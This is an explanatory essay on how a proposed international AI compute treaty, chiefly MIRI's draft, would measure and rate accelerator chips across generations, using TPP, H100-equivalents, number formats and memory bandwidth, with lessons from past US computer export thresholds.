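# Keeping AI compute treaty metrics valid across new accelerator generations

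## What would an AI compute treaty count, and in what unit?

An AI compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the computing power used for AI. No such treaty exists. Researchers who fear that future AI systems could escape human control have proposed one, partly because inspectors can find and count chips, unlike ideas for better algorithms. But chips differ enormously in how much computation they can do. If a treaty only counted chips, an old graphics card would count the same as the newest data-centre processor. The parties would need a unit of computing power and a figure for how many units each type of chip counts as.

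### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. An AI model is, physically, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both come down mostly to multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, and an accelerator does a great many of these multiplications and additions side by side. Makers give its speed in operations per second, usually in TFLOP/s, where one TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second. (FLOP without the "per second" is an amount of work. The two are easy to confuse.)

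A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how the chip encodes each number, so a speed figure is meaningful only if the format is specified. FP16 uses 16 bits per number and can represent about 65,000 values, FP8 uses 8 bits and can represent 256, and FP4 uses 4 bits and can represent 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip designed for them can process more of them each second, often twice as many for each halving of the length. Shorter numbers are also less precise, and how much precision a model can lose depends on the model and the skill of the engineers.

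Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, also affects a chip's performance. Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,000 gigabytes a second. When serving a single user, the chip has to read all the weights for each new fragment of text, so it can produce at most 20 fragments a second, however fast its arithmetic. When the chip serves many users at once, they share each read of the weights, and in training each read is shared across even more text. Arithmetic speed is therefore a better guide to how fast a chip trains a model than to how fast it answers one user.

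### Limiting the work or limiting the machines

A treaty could limit the total number of operations in a model's training run. It could also limit the hardware capacity that someone owns or gathers in one place, whatever they use it for.

The fullest proposal to date covers both training compute and hardware. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the proposed limit. They would also forbid large concentrations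 of chips outside monitored facilities.

The hardware limit exists because a training run is hard to see from outside. Inspectors can establish how many chips a site has and how long they ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, verifiers check the entries, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Converting chip-hours into operations requires a speed for each type of chip, so even a treaty that limited only training runs would need an agreed figure for each type.

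That figure is the chip's *rating*, the number of treaty units that one chip of the type counts for. The *exchange rate* between two types is the ratio of their ratings, and a *cap* is the total number of units a party may hold. In a hypothetical case where chip A is rated 2.4 and chip B is rated 0.8, one A counts for three Bs. Under a cap of one million units, a party with no other chips could hold 1.25 million Bs. If the parties then raised B's rating to 1.0, that party would be 250,000 units over its cap without having bought any more chips.

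### Total processing performance

The United States already has a measure that could serve as a rating, because its export controls use one to sort chips. It is called total processing performance, or TPP, and the MIRI drafters borrow it. Their formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The factor of two is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The formula uses the "non-sparse" speed, which excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros in the data.

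The drafters put the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 990 TFLOP/s in FP16. That is 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, so the TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. The definition gives no FP8 speed, but the drafters' estimates of training time (below) imply about 1,980 trillion FP8 operations a second. Multiplying that by 8 bits also gives 15,840.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If halving the bit length exactly doubles the speed, TPP stays the same, so nobody can change the chip's rating by quoting its speed in a more flattering format. TPP is also easy to check against a maker's published specifications. Its weakness is that it leaves out memory bandwidth. Two chips with the same arithmetic performance and very different memories get the same TPP, although one may serve users much faster.

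### The H100-equivalent in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty, published on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the H100-equivalent as its unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 SXM (the version of the chip made for large servers), which the draft defines as "990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840".

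The "or" in the definition makes it ambiguous for chips other than the H100, because the two figures can then give different counts. Suppose a chip designed to favour short formats does 1,980 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 11,880 in FP4. It is worth 2 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed but 3 by TPP in FP4. The definition does not specify which format to use when a chip supports several, and the choice would matter a lot to a government with a few hundred thousand of these chips.

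The unit is mainly used to define a "covered chip cluster", which parties would have to place under monitoring. A cluster is covered if it totals more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines have a total bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. The chips' memory bandwidth plays no part in this definition either. The drafters' examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPUv6e chips, and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers would total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they would not be covered. The Google example implies that the drafters value each TPUv6e at more than half an H100, though they give no rating for it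 or for the Huawei chip.

The 16 is a threshold for monitoring, not a cap. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing chips and use them for permitted purposes. But the arithmetic is the same as for a cap, with smaller numbers. A site with 20 chips of a new type would be outside the treaty if each chip were rated 0.75, but inside it if each were rated 0.85.

The drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It justify counting operations per second, and setting the limit at 16 H100s' worth, mostly by the fit with the limits on training runs. Capacity multiplied by time gives operations, so a limit on capacity can be converted into a limit on operations over a given period. Sixteen H100s working in FP8 at half their peak speed would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs, which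 the drafters think acceptable, but would find prohibited runs impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the drafters think no hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident. They expect that inspectors could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They accept that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, but still think it might have to come down to 8.

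This argument relies heavily on the two-year figure, which depends on the number format. In FP16 the same 16 chips would need four years. Another chip could reach the H100's TPP in FP4, at 3,960 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of these would still count as 16 H100-equivalents, but they would perform 10²⁴ operations in one year. The draft's own rules cause this mismatch. TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, but for training runs the draft counts either the FP16 equivalent or the raw total of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a short operation uses up as much of the allowance as a long one. Whether FP4 operations improve a model as much as FP8 ones is a separate question, and the answer probably changes with training methods. Either way, clusters with the same rating can take different amounts of time to exceed the training limit, without any change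 to the treaty's definitions.

The threshold can also become outdated even if every rating stays accurate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a threshold of 16 would have to drop to about 5 after one year to keep out the same models. They propose restricting research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips, and they admit they don't like the idea.

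### Which chips count at all

The treaty's list of AI chips has to include a chip type before that type can have a rating, so leaving a type off the list is in effect rating it at zero.

The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips is unfinished. It covers specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs and TPUs, as well as other hardware that users can effectively repurpose for AI. Bracketed notes leave a more precise definition, and a fuller list of chip-making equipment, to annexes. The only firm limit is that an AI chip must be made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which excludes little that matters because 28-nanometre technology is now old.

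The description combines two criteria that can conflict. "Designed primarily for" depends on the maker's purpose, which the maker can describe as it likes, and nobody knows in advance what users will manage to do with hardware that might be "effectively repurposed". Gaming graphics cards are hard to classify under these criteria because they are GPUs, people train small models on them, and there are a great many of them.

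Scher and Thiergart expect verifiers to name certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. This is workable and probably unavoidable, but whoever keeps the list has the difficult job of deciding which chips belong on it. Two other issues in the report make that job harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that training spread over many sites could let modest groups of chips, say 5,000 each, carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. They also recommend early work on chips that can do only inference. Such a chip might have a very high TPP but be useless for training. Negotiators of a treaty aimed at training would have reason to rate it low, but they couldn't do so using TPP alone.

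### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

MIRI's proposal depends on the United States and China leading it together, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. Diplomacy in late 2026 has been about other things.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

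Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's prepared remarks for a speech on 10 November covered a direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. The report on those remarks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions no limit on computing power, and the summit in Shenzhen the following week did not produce one. The Chinese account of the meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi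 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The two governments do discuss chips, but as a trade dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. If that continues, the two largest parties to any treaty would hold mostly different hardware, and any conversion rate between Nvidia and Huawei chips would favour one party.

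Renting also complicates a cap. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. A cap on what a party *holds* would count those chips toward the total of the country where they are located, or perhaps of the company that owns them. If the aim is to limit what China can train, the treaty would have to specify that they count toward China's total.

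## Why does a chip rating go out of date?

A chip's rating can become wrong even though its circuits don't change after it leaves the factory. Its owners may start using it for different work or get better software for it. More often, the cause is a newer chip. The parties agree on a formula that ranks today's chips sensibly, and then a manufacturer releases a design that the formula rates badly. The exchange rate between the old and new chips is then wrong, even though everyone has applied the rules correctly. The formula in the MIRI draft would misrate chips that Nvidia and Huawei already list.

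### What the makers publish

The table below gives each chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s. Some figures are a maker's number for a whole server or rack, divided by the number of chips in it. All are dense speeds, as the TPP formula requires, but makers often print the larger "sparse" figure instead. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16, which is twice the dense rate. Halving the sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. For the fastest version of the B300, Nvidia gives 20,000 sparse and 15,000 dense in FP4. For Rubin, the next generation, it gives 50,000 and 35,000, and labels the sparse figure "inference" and the dense one "training".

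| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP from FP16 | Highest TPP | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,800 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,800 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (eight-chip server) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 (eight-chip server) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 (72-chip rack) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 8 |
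| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 19.2 to 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | none | none | 12,500 | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (as announced) | not given | 1,000 | 2,000 | not given | 8,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (eight-chip server) | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 6,800 | 6,800 | 4 |

The 910C's speed is the least certain number here. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) said that 384 of these chips together deliver 300,000 TFLOP/s, or about 780 each, but he didn't specify the number format. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)* lists 800 TFLOP/s in FP16, so he probably meant FP16.

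### New number formats

A chip has the same TPP at every precision as long as halving the bit length of the numbers doubles the speed. This holds for the H100 and B200 but not for the B300, because Nvidia kept the B200's FP16 and FP8 speeds and raised only FP4, which now runs three times as fast as FP8.

The two halves of the MIRI definition give different counts for the B300. In a 72-chip rack, each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and 3.8 by TPP in FP4. (In the slower eight-chip server, it counts as 2.3 or 3.4.) A government with 400,000 of the rack version would therefore hold either 1.0 million or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap is more than twofold for Rubin, which counts as 4.0 by the first measure and 8.8 by the second.

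Which number is right depends on how much useful work people can do in FP4, and that has been changing. With only 16 possible values, plain FP4 is too coarse for many models. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, reduces this problem by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, so that a block of very small numbers and a block of large ones can each use all 16 values. A further factor scales the whole table. Nvidia claims the results are often within about 1% of FP8 accuracy.

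The scale factors also make it unclear how long an NVFP4 number is. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit factor, which adds half a bit per number. The B300's TPP is 60,000 if "bit length" in the TPP formula means the number alone, and 67,500 if it includes the number's share of the scale factor. The draft doesn't say which it means, presumably because the question doesn't arise for an H100.

Huawei has its own number formats. Xu said that one of them, the 8-bit HiF8, comes close to FP16 in precision while running about as efficiently as FP8. TPP weights an HiF8 operation like any other 8-bit operation, so an Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 TFLOP/s in HiF8, counts as about half an H100. If Xu's claim is right and HiF8 can stand in for FP16, the chip would do roughly the FP16 work of a whole H100. The claim needs an independent test before a treaty relies on it. Huawei also plans a 4-bit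 format, HiF4, for the Ascend 960, and Xu says it will be more precise than other makers' FP4.

Sometimes two chips share no format in which to compare them. Huawei advertises its Atlas 350 card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in FP4, but the H20 has no FP4 circuits. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* concluded that nobody can verify the ratio.

A rating based on one established number format can also go out of date, because chipmakers drop formats as well as add them. Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second for a server with eight B200s, but only 3,000 trillion for one with eight B300s. A treaty that had settled on 8-bit integers, a reasonable choice when the H100 came out, would rate the newer B300 at one twenty-fourth of the B200.

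The move to shorter formats also leaves Huawei's Ascend 950 with a *lower* TPP than the 910C it follows: 8,000 on Xu's figures or 6,800 on the server specifications, against about 12,500. One likely reason is that the 910C package contains two dies (single pieces of silicon), while the 950 appears to have one compute die. The 950's main arithmetic improvement is support for FP8 and FP4, which the 910C lacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. A new format raises TPP only if the chip runs it disproportionately fast.

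If a party replaced its 910Cs one for one with 950s, its treaty total would therefore fall by 36% to 46%. But Xu said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip 910C system and serve them 26.5 times as fast. It has 21.3 times as many chips, so each chip would be about 20% slower in training but 24% faster in inference. These are a vendor's projections, and dividing by the number of chips is crude because big systems lose time to communication. Still, they suggest that TPP would overstate the fall in training performance and show a fall in inference performance when it had actually risen.

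### From arithmetic to memory bandwidth

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. Whether the H200 should have a higher rating depends on what its owner uses it for.

Engineers estimate this with the *roofline* model, which takes whichever of two limits is lower:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

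Operations per byte is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Suppose a chip serves a model in FP16. Each weight takes 2 bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each user. That is one operation per byte with one user, and about 100 with 100 users at once. These figures ignore the stored text of each user's conversation, which the chip also has to read and can't share between users. Training usually has far more operations per byte and is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed.

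Here are the attainable FP16 speeds, in TFLOP/s, of an H100 and an Ascend 950DT with the server specifications:

| Operations per byte | H100 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 989 | 425 |
| 200 | 670 | 425 |
| 127 | 425 | 425 |
| 50 | 168 | 200 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

By TPP, one H100 counts as 2.3 of the Huawei chips, which is about right for workloads that do 500 operations per byte. Below 127 operations per byte, the Huawei chip is faster. Below about 106, only bandwidth limits the two chips, and the Huawei chip is 19% faster. At the bottom of the table, both chips use less than 1% of their rated arithmetic. These figures are modelled ceilings rather than measurements, and poor software can keep a chip well below its ceiling. But no improvement in software would make the TPP ratio correct at both ends of the table.

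Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory bandwidth matters in training but think it matters less than operations per second. This is reasonable for the big training runs they want to stop. It becomes less reasonable as more computing power goes into serving models or into reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model writes many attempts at a task and so spends much of its time generating text.

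The shift can also go the other way. Inference has two stages. In *prefill*, the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and little bandwidth. In *decode*, it writes the answer one fragment at a time, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Xu noted that AI agents work with longer and longer inputs and so need more arithmetic before the first word of an answer. A treaty that had adjusted its ratings for mostly decode workloads might have to adjust them back.

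### What counts as one chip

Rating chips individually requires agreement on where one chip ends. Each B300 consists of two dies joined by a 10 TB/s connection, and software treats them as a single processor. Nvidia sells the pair as one GPU. Rubin also has two dies, but Nvidia has changed how it counts them. TechSpot described a planned Rubin rack called the NVL144, with 3.6 million TFLOP/s in FP4. Nvidia now sells a rack with the same total performance under the name NVL72 and lists it as having 72 GPUs.

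The rack's hardware is the same under either name, but the sparse speed per "GPU" is 25,000 TFLOP/s on the old count and 50,000 TFLOP/s on the new one. If a treaty annex took its rating from the old announcement and inspectors counted packages, they would miss half of the rack's capacity. Xu used the old count in his keynote when he said that Huawei's 8,192-chip system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's. On Nvidia's present count, it would have about 114 times as many. Defining a chip as either a package or a die would prevent this mistake, as long as the annex and the inspectors used the same definition.

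Chipmakers also describe much larger systems as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack "behave as a single accelerator", and Xu calls a Huawei system of thousands of chips a single logical machine. The MIRI draft adds up the TPP of the individual chips, which avoids arguments over what to call a single machine. But it also counts 72 chips in one tightly connected rack the same as 72 chips in nine separate servers, although the rack can run a larger model and loses less time moving data.

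Even a chip with a clear boundary can have several speeds. A B200 does 9,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 in the eight-chip server, but 10,000 in the rack that Nvidia builds around the same chip. Xu announced 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 for the Ascend 950DT, but Huawei's specifications work out at 804 per chip for an eight-chip server and 919 for a 64-chip cabinet. Rubin's memory bandwidth has also changed. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s, raised its target to 22, and would probably ship the first chips at closer to 20. Nvidia now lists 22 TB/s for Rubin in an eight-chip server and 19.2 in the rack. If an annex listed only "Rubin" or "Ascend 950DT", parties could dispute which figure applied.

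### Better software on the same chip

Better software can bring a chip closer to its peak speed but not past it. If new software raises the share of peak speed that goes to useful work from 40% to 50%, the chip does a quarter more work, but its TPP stays the same. Huawei may have much of this improvement still to come. Xu said that customers had raised many issues with the Ascend chips, and that Huawei would open up most of their software by the end of 2025. A rating based on measured speed would later undervalue the chips if it were agreed before their software matured, a problem TPP avoids only because it doesn't measure the effect of software.

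New methods can also make a faster format usable for work that once needed a slower one. In 2025 Nvidia presented NVFP4 mainly as a format for inference. It now claims that Rubin has four times the B200's "NVFP4 training FLOPS", a ratio that is correct only if the B200's dense FP4 speed counts as training speed. An owner who can move a training run from FP8 to FP4 gets up to twice the peak arithmetic from an installed B200, but the chip's TPP is 36,000 in both formats.

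The largest gain from software in the makers' tables is in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. Rubin's FP64 circuits reach 33 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the B200's 37. Nvidia also lists 200 TFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication on Rubin, more than five times the B200's figure. Rubin reaches this speed with software that gets the same kind of result from its low-precision circuits. The example shows how far apart two accurate figures for the same chip can be, but neither rating went wrong later, since Nvidia published both together. AI work also has little use for FP64.

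### Chips built for inference

Scher and Thiergart wanted inference-only chips to support a treaty. Chipmakers are already designing chips for particular stages of inference, but for commercial reasons. These chips are hard to rate, and they may still be useful for training.

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950. They have the same compute die but different memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s, is for prefill, and the 950DT, with 4 TB/s, is for decode and training. Both have the same TPP rating. An equal rating is hard to defend for decode, where the DT could be up to 2.5 times as fast. But for work with more than about 270 operations per byte, which includes a lot of training, the roofline model predicts the same speed for both chips. Huawei's prefill label describes the work for which the PR is good value, so negotiators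 couldn't safely use it to give the chip a lower rating.

Nvidia has also announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* explains that prefill barely uses memory bandwidth, so running it on an ordinary Rubin wastes that chip's expensive memory. A prefill chip has a high TPP for its price, and a cap in TPP would count its arithmetic toward its owner's limit even though that arithmetic is of little help in decode.

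The Groq 3, which Nvidia sells in racks to work alongside Rubin, goes to the other extreme. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* gives it about 500 megabytes of memory and about 80 TB/s of bandwidth. One Groq 3 is worth about four Rubins by bandwidth, but it would take 576 of them to match one Rubin's memory capacity. A model with a trillion weights in NVFP4 needs about 560 gigabytes, so it would fill more than 1,100 Groq chips. Nvidia projects that using the two chips together will give up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt on the largest models. If anything close to that is true, the value of a Groq 3 depends on whether its owner also has Rubins, and no fixed rating per chip can account for that.

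### How the MIRI draft changed

The MIRI drafters have already had to revise their measure. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents applied only to a cluster's computing capacity. The later paper by Scher and colleagues also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of total accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The paper also corrects the H100's speed from 990 to 989 TFLOP/s and its TPP from 15,840 to 15,824. This correction is trivial for one chip, but it adds about 1,000 H100-equivalents to the total of a party that holds a million.

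The revision isn't quite finished. The H100-equivalent still measures only operations per second, not memory, and the article on moving chips into monitored facilities still describes a covered cluster only by its "capacity".

The memory limit doesn't change how many H100s a cluster can have before it is covered, because the drafters derived the limit from that chip, but it lowers the number a lot for some other chips. An H200 has the H100's arithmetic and 141 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of them is now covered from 10 chips instead of 17. For the Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, the number drops from 21 to 11. Two Rubins already exceed the limit on TPP, so the memory trigger doesn't affect them. A government that relied on 910Cs would therefore have to declare sites starting at about half the previous size, while one that was buying Rubins would declare the same sites as before. This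 difference didn't matter to the drafters, who were writing an illustration, but in a real negotiation between Washington and Beijing, somebody would calculate it on the first day.

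## What do revisions of computer export thresholds show?

The MIRI drafters have revised their measure only on paper, but the United States has been revising one in law since 1991, when the Commerce Department began using a performance formula to decide which computers needed an export licence. The government has often changed the *threshold*, the score above which an export needs a licence. It has less often changed the *metric*, the formula that produces the score, and replacing it the first time took years. A treaty would have to allow for both kinds of change.

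### A thousandfold rise

The first metric was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Roughly, the formula took each processor's maximum operations per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it processed, and combined the results into a score for the whole machine. Like TPP, CTP measured a computer's theoretical performance rather than its speed on any particular program.

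In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and exports to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically impossible. The argument was mostly about tier 3, around 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The thresholds for tier 3 rose as follows:

| Date | Threshold for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
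|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| End of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the threshold. The threshold rose mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By August 2000 a single mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, more than the 1996 limit for a whole computer sold to a military buyer. In 1991, the year Commerce adopted MTOPS, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete, though the appendix didn't represent the panel's views.

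Raising the threshold quickly reduced the number of computer exports that the government licensed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997. Because civilian and military buyers in China and Russia had different thresholds, exporters now had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had, sometimes without information that only the government held. Some computers went to the two countries without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The government dropped the double threshold in 2000. A treaty that gave one chip a high rating for training and a low rating for inference would create a similar problem, because someone would have to establish how each owner was using it.

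### How officials chose the level

The government did have a method for setting thresholds. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, provided a framework for testing whether the controls still made sense and for suggesting new levels. Goodman and Wolcott applied it again with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They listed three premises that had to hold:

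- Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved properly without high-performance computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The third premise in effect sets a floor for the threshold, since licensing machines that anyone can get is pointless. The first sets a ceiling, since a threshold above what the important applications need would leave those applications uncontrolled. The floor rises as computers improve, so somebody has to keep reassessing the limits, and if the floor passes the ceiling, no threshold will work. In 1998 the three authors thought export controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify applications that clearly met all three conditions.

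In 1995 Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, rising to 7,000 by 1997. They judged a computer's controllability by its power, size, ease of upgrading, sales volume, sales channels, and the price of its cheapest version. They also assumed that makers would lose track of a model about two years after its release, as the first buyers replaced their machines. Many American security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. The civilian threshold of 7,000 was therefore close to what their method would have produced.

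The GAO's auditors said the study had no empirical evidence that computers below its floor were uncontrollable, never calculated the cost of controlling them, and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them, which was part of its task. Goodman replied that the government didn't collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when the study considered everything below 4,000 uncontrollable. These criticisms are serious, but they are mostly about the method's inputs. The framework itself seems sensible, and a treaty body could use something like it to review a monitoring threshold.

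Later officials relied more on forecasts. The August 2000 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the 26,000 they expected from eight-processor machines in early 2001. For the rise to 190,000, the President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. The GAO contacted the ten companies listed in the report and found in May 2002 that only one, Unisys, was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to.

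The forecast had come from the industry, and a letter from a coalition of computer companies had prompted the revision. Commerce officials said they hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally, but the department insisted that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department conceded some gaps but argued that the threshold hardly mattered any more, because countries could link smaller computers. The GAO was clearly right that the forecast was wrong, but whether the higher threshold did much harm depends partly on how good those linked computers were. The episode does show how easily a regulator can treat a manufacturer's sales forecast as a technical fact.

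### Replacing the metric

In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its CTP score by a factor of two. The group still considered CTP adequate for a single processor, but advised the government to re-evaluate any control measure every two years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was "outdated and invalid". The score depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records the same complaint from the computer industry.

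A better formula wouldn't have solved the separate problem of clustering. When the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, people had linked uncontrolled computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS. The government licensed individual machines, so it had no control over what buyers built from many small ones. The MIRI draft avoids this gap by adding up the chips in a cluster, provided that inspectors can find them.

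CTP also gave too much weight to operations on short numbers. Suppose a processor does 16-bit operations four times as fast as 64-bit ones, and the formula gives each 16-bit operation half the weight. The processor then scores twice as high on its 16-bit speed as on its 64-bit speed, though it is no better at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need. In the 1990s makers added fast short-number circuits to cheap processors for video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes the export rules, said in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that counting these operations overstated the scientific ability of such machines by up to a factor of two. TPP corrects this by giving a 16-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one. But scores are inflated again whenever a maker speeds up a short format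 by more than its lower weight offsets, as Nvidia did with FP4 on the B300.

Experts proposed many replacements for CTP. One was to count processors, but the Commerce Department's technical advisers noted that nobody agreed on what a processor was. Another was the Linpack benchmark, but its results changed with the operating system, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways around any benchmark. A Defense Department programme was considering a measure of the bandwidth between processor and memory. The Bureau later said that the alternatives raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

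Sandia National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described a way to update the threshold automatically. Every six months, or when a company petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to determine which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The threshold would then be a multiple of one such processor's performance. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that the index had nothing to do with national security.

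Indexing suits export controls better than it would suit a treaty. An export control is meant to preserve a lead, so its threshold can rise as everyone's computers improve. A treaty cap that rose with the speed of new chips would stop limiting computing power, and a monitoring threshold like the MIRI draft's would probably have to fall as algorithms improve. The thousandfold rise in export thresholds is a poor model for a treaty, even if every step was justified.

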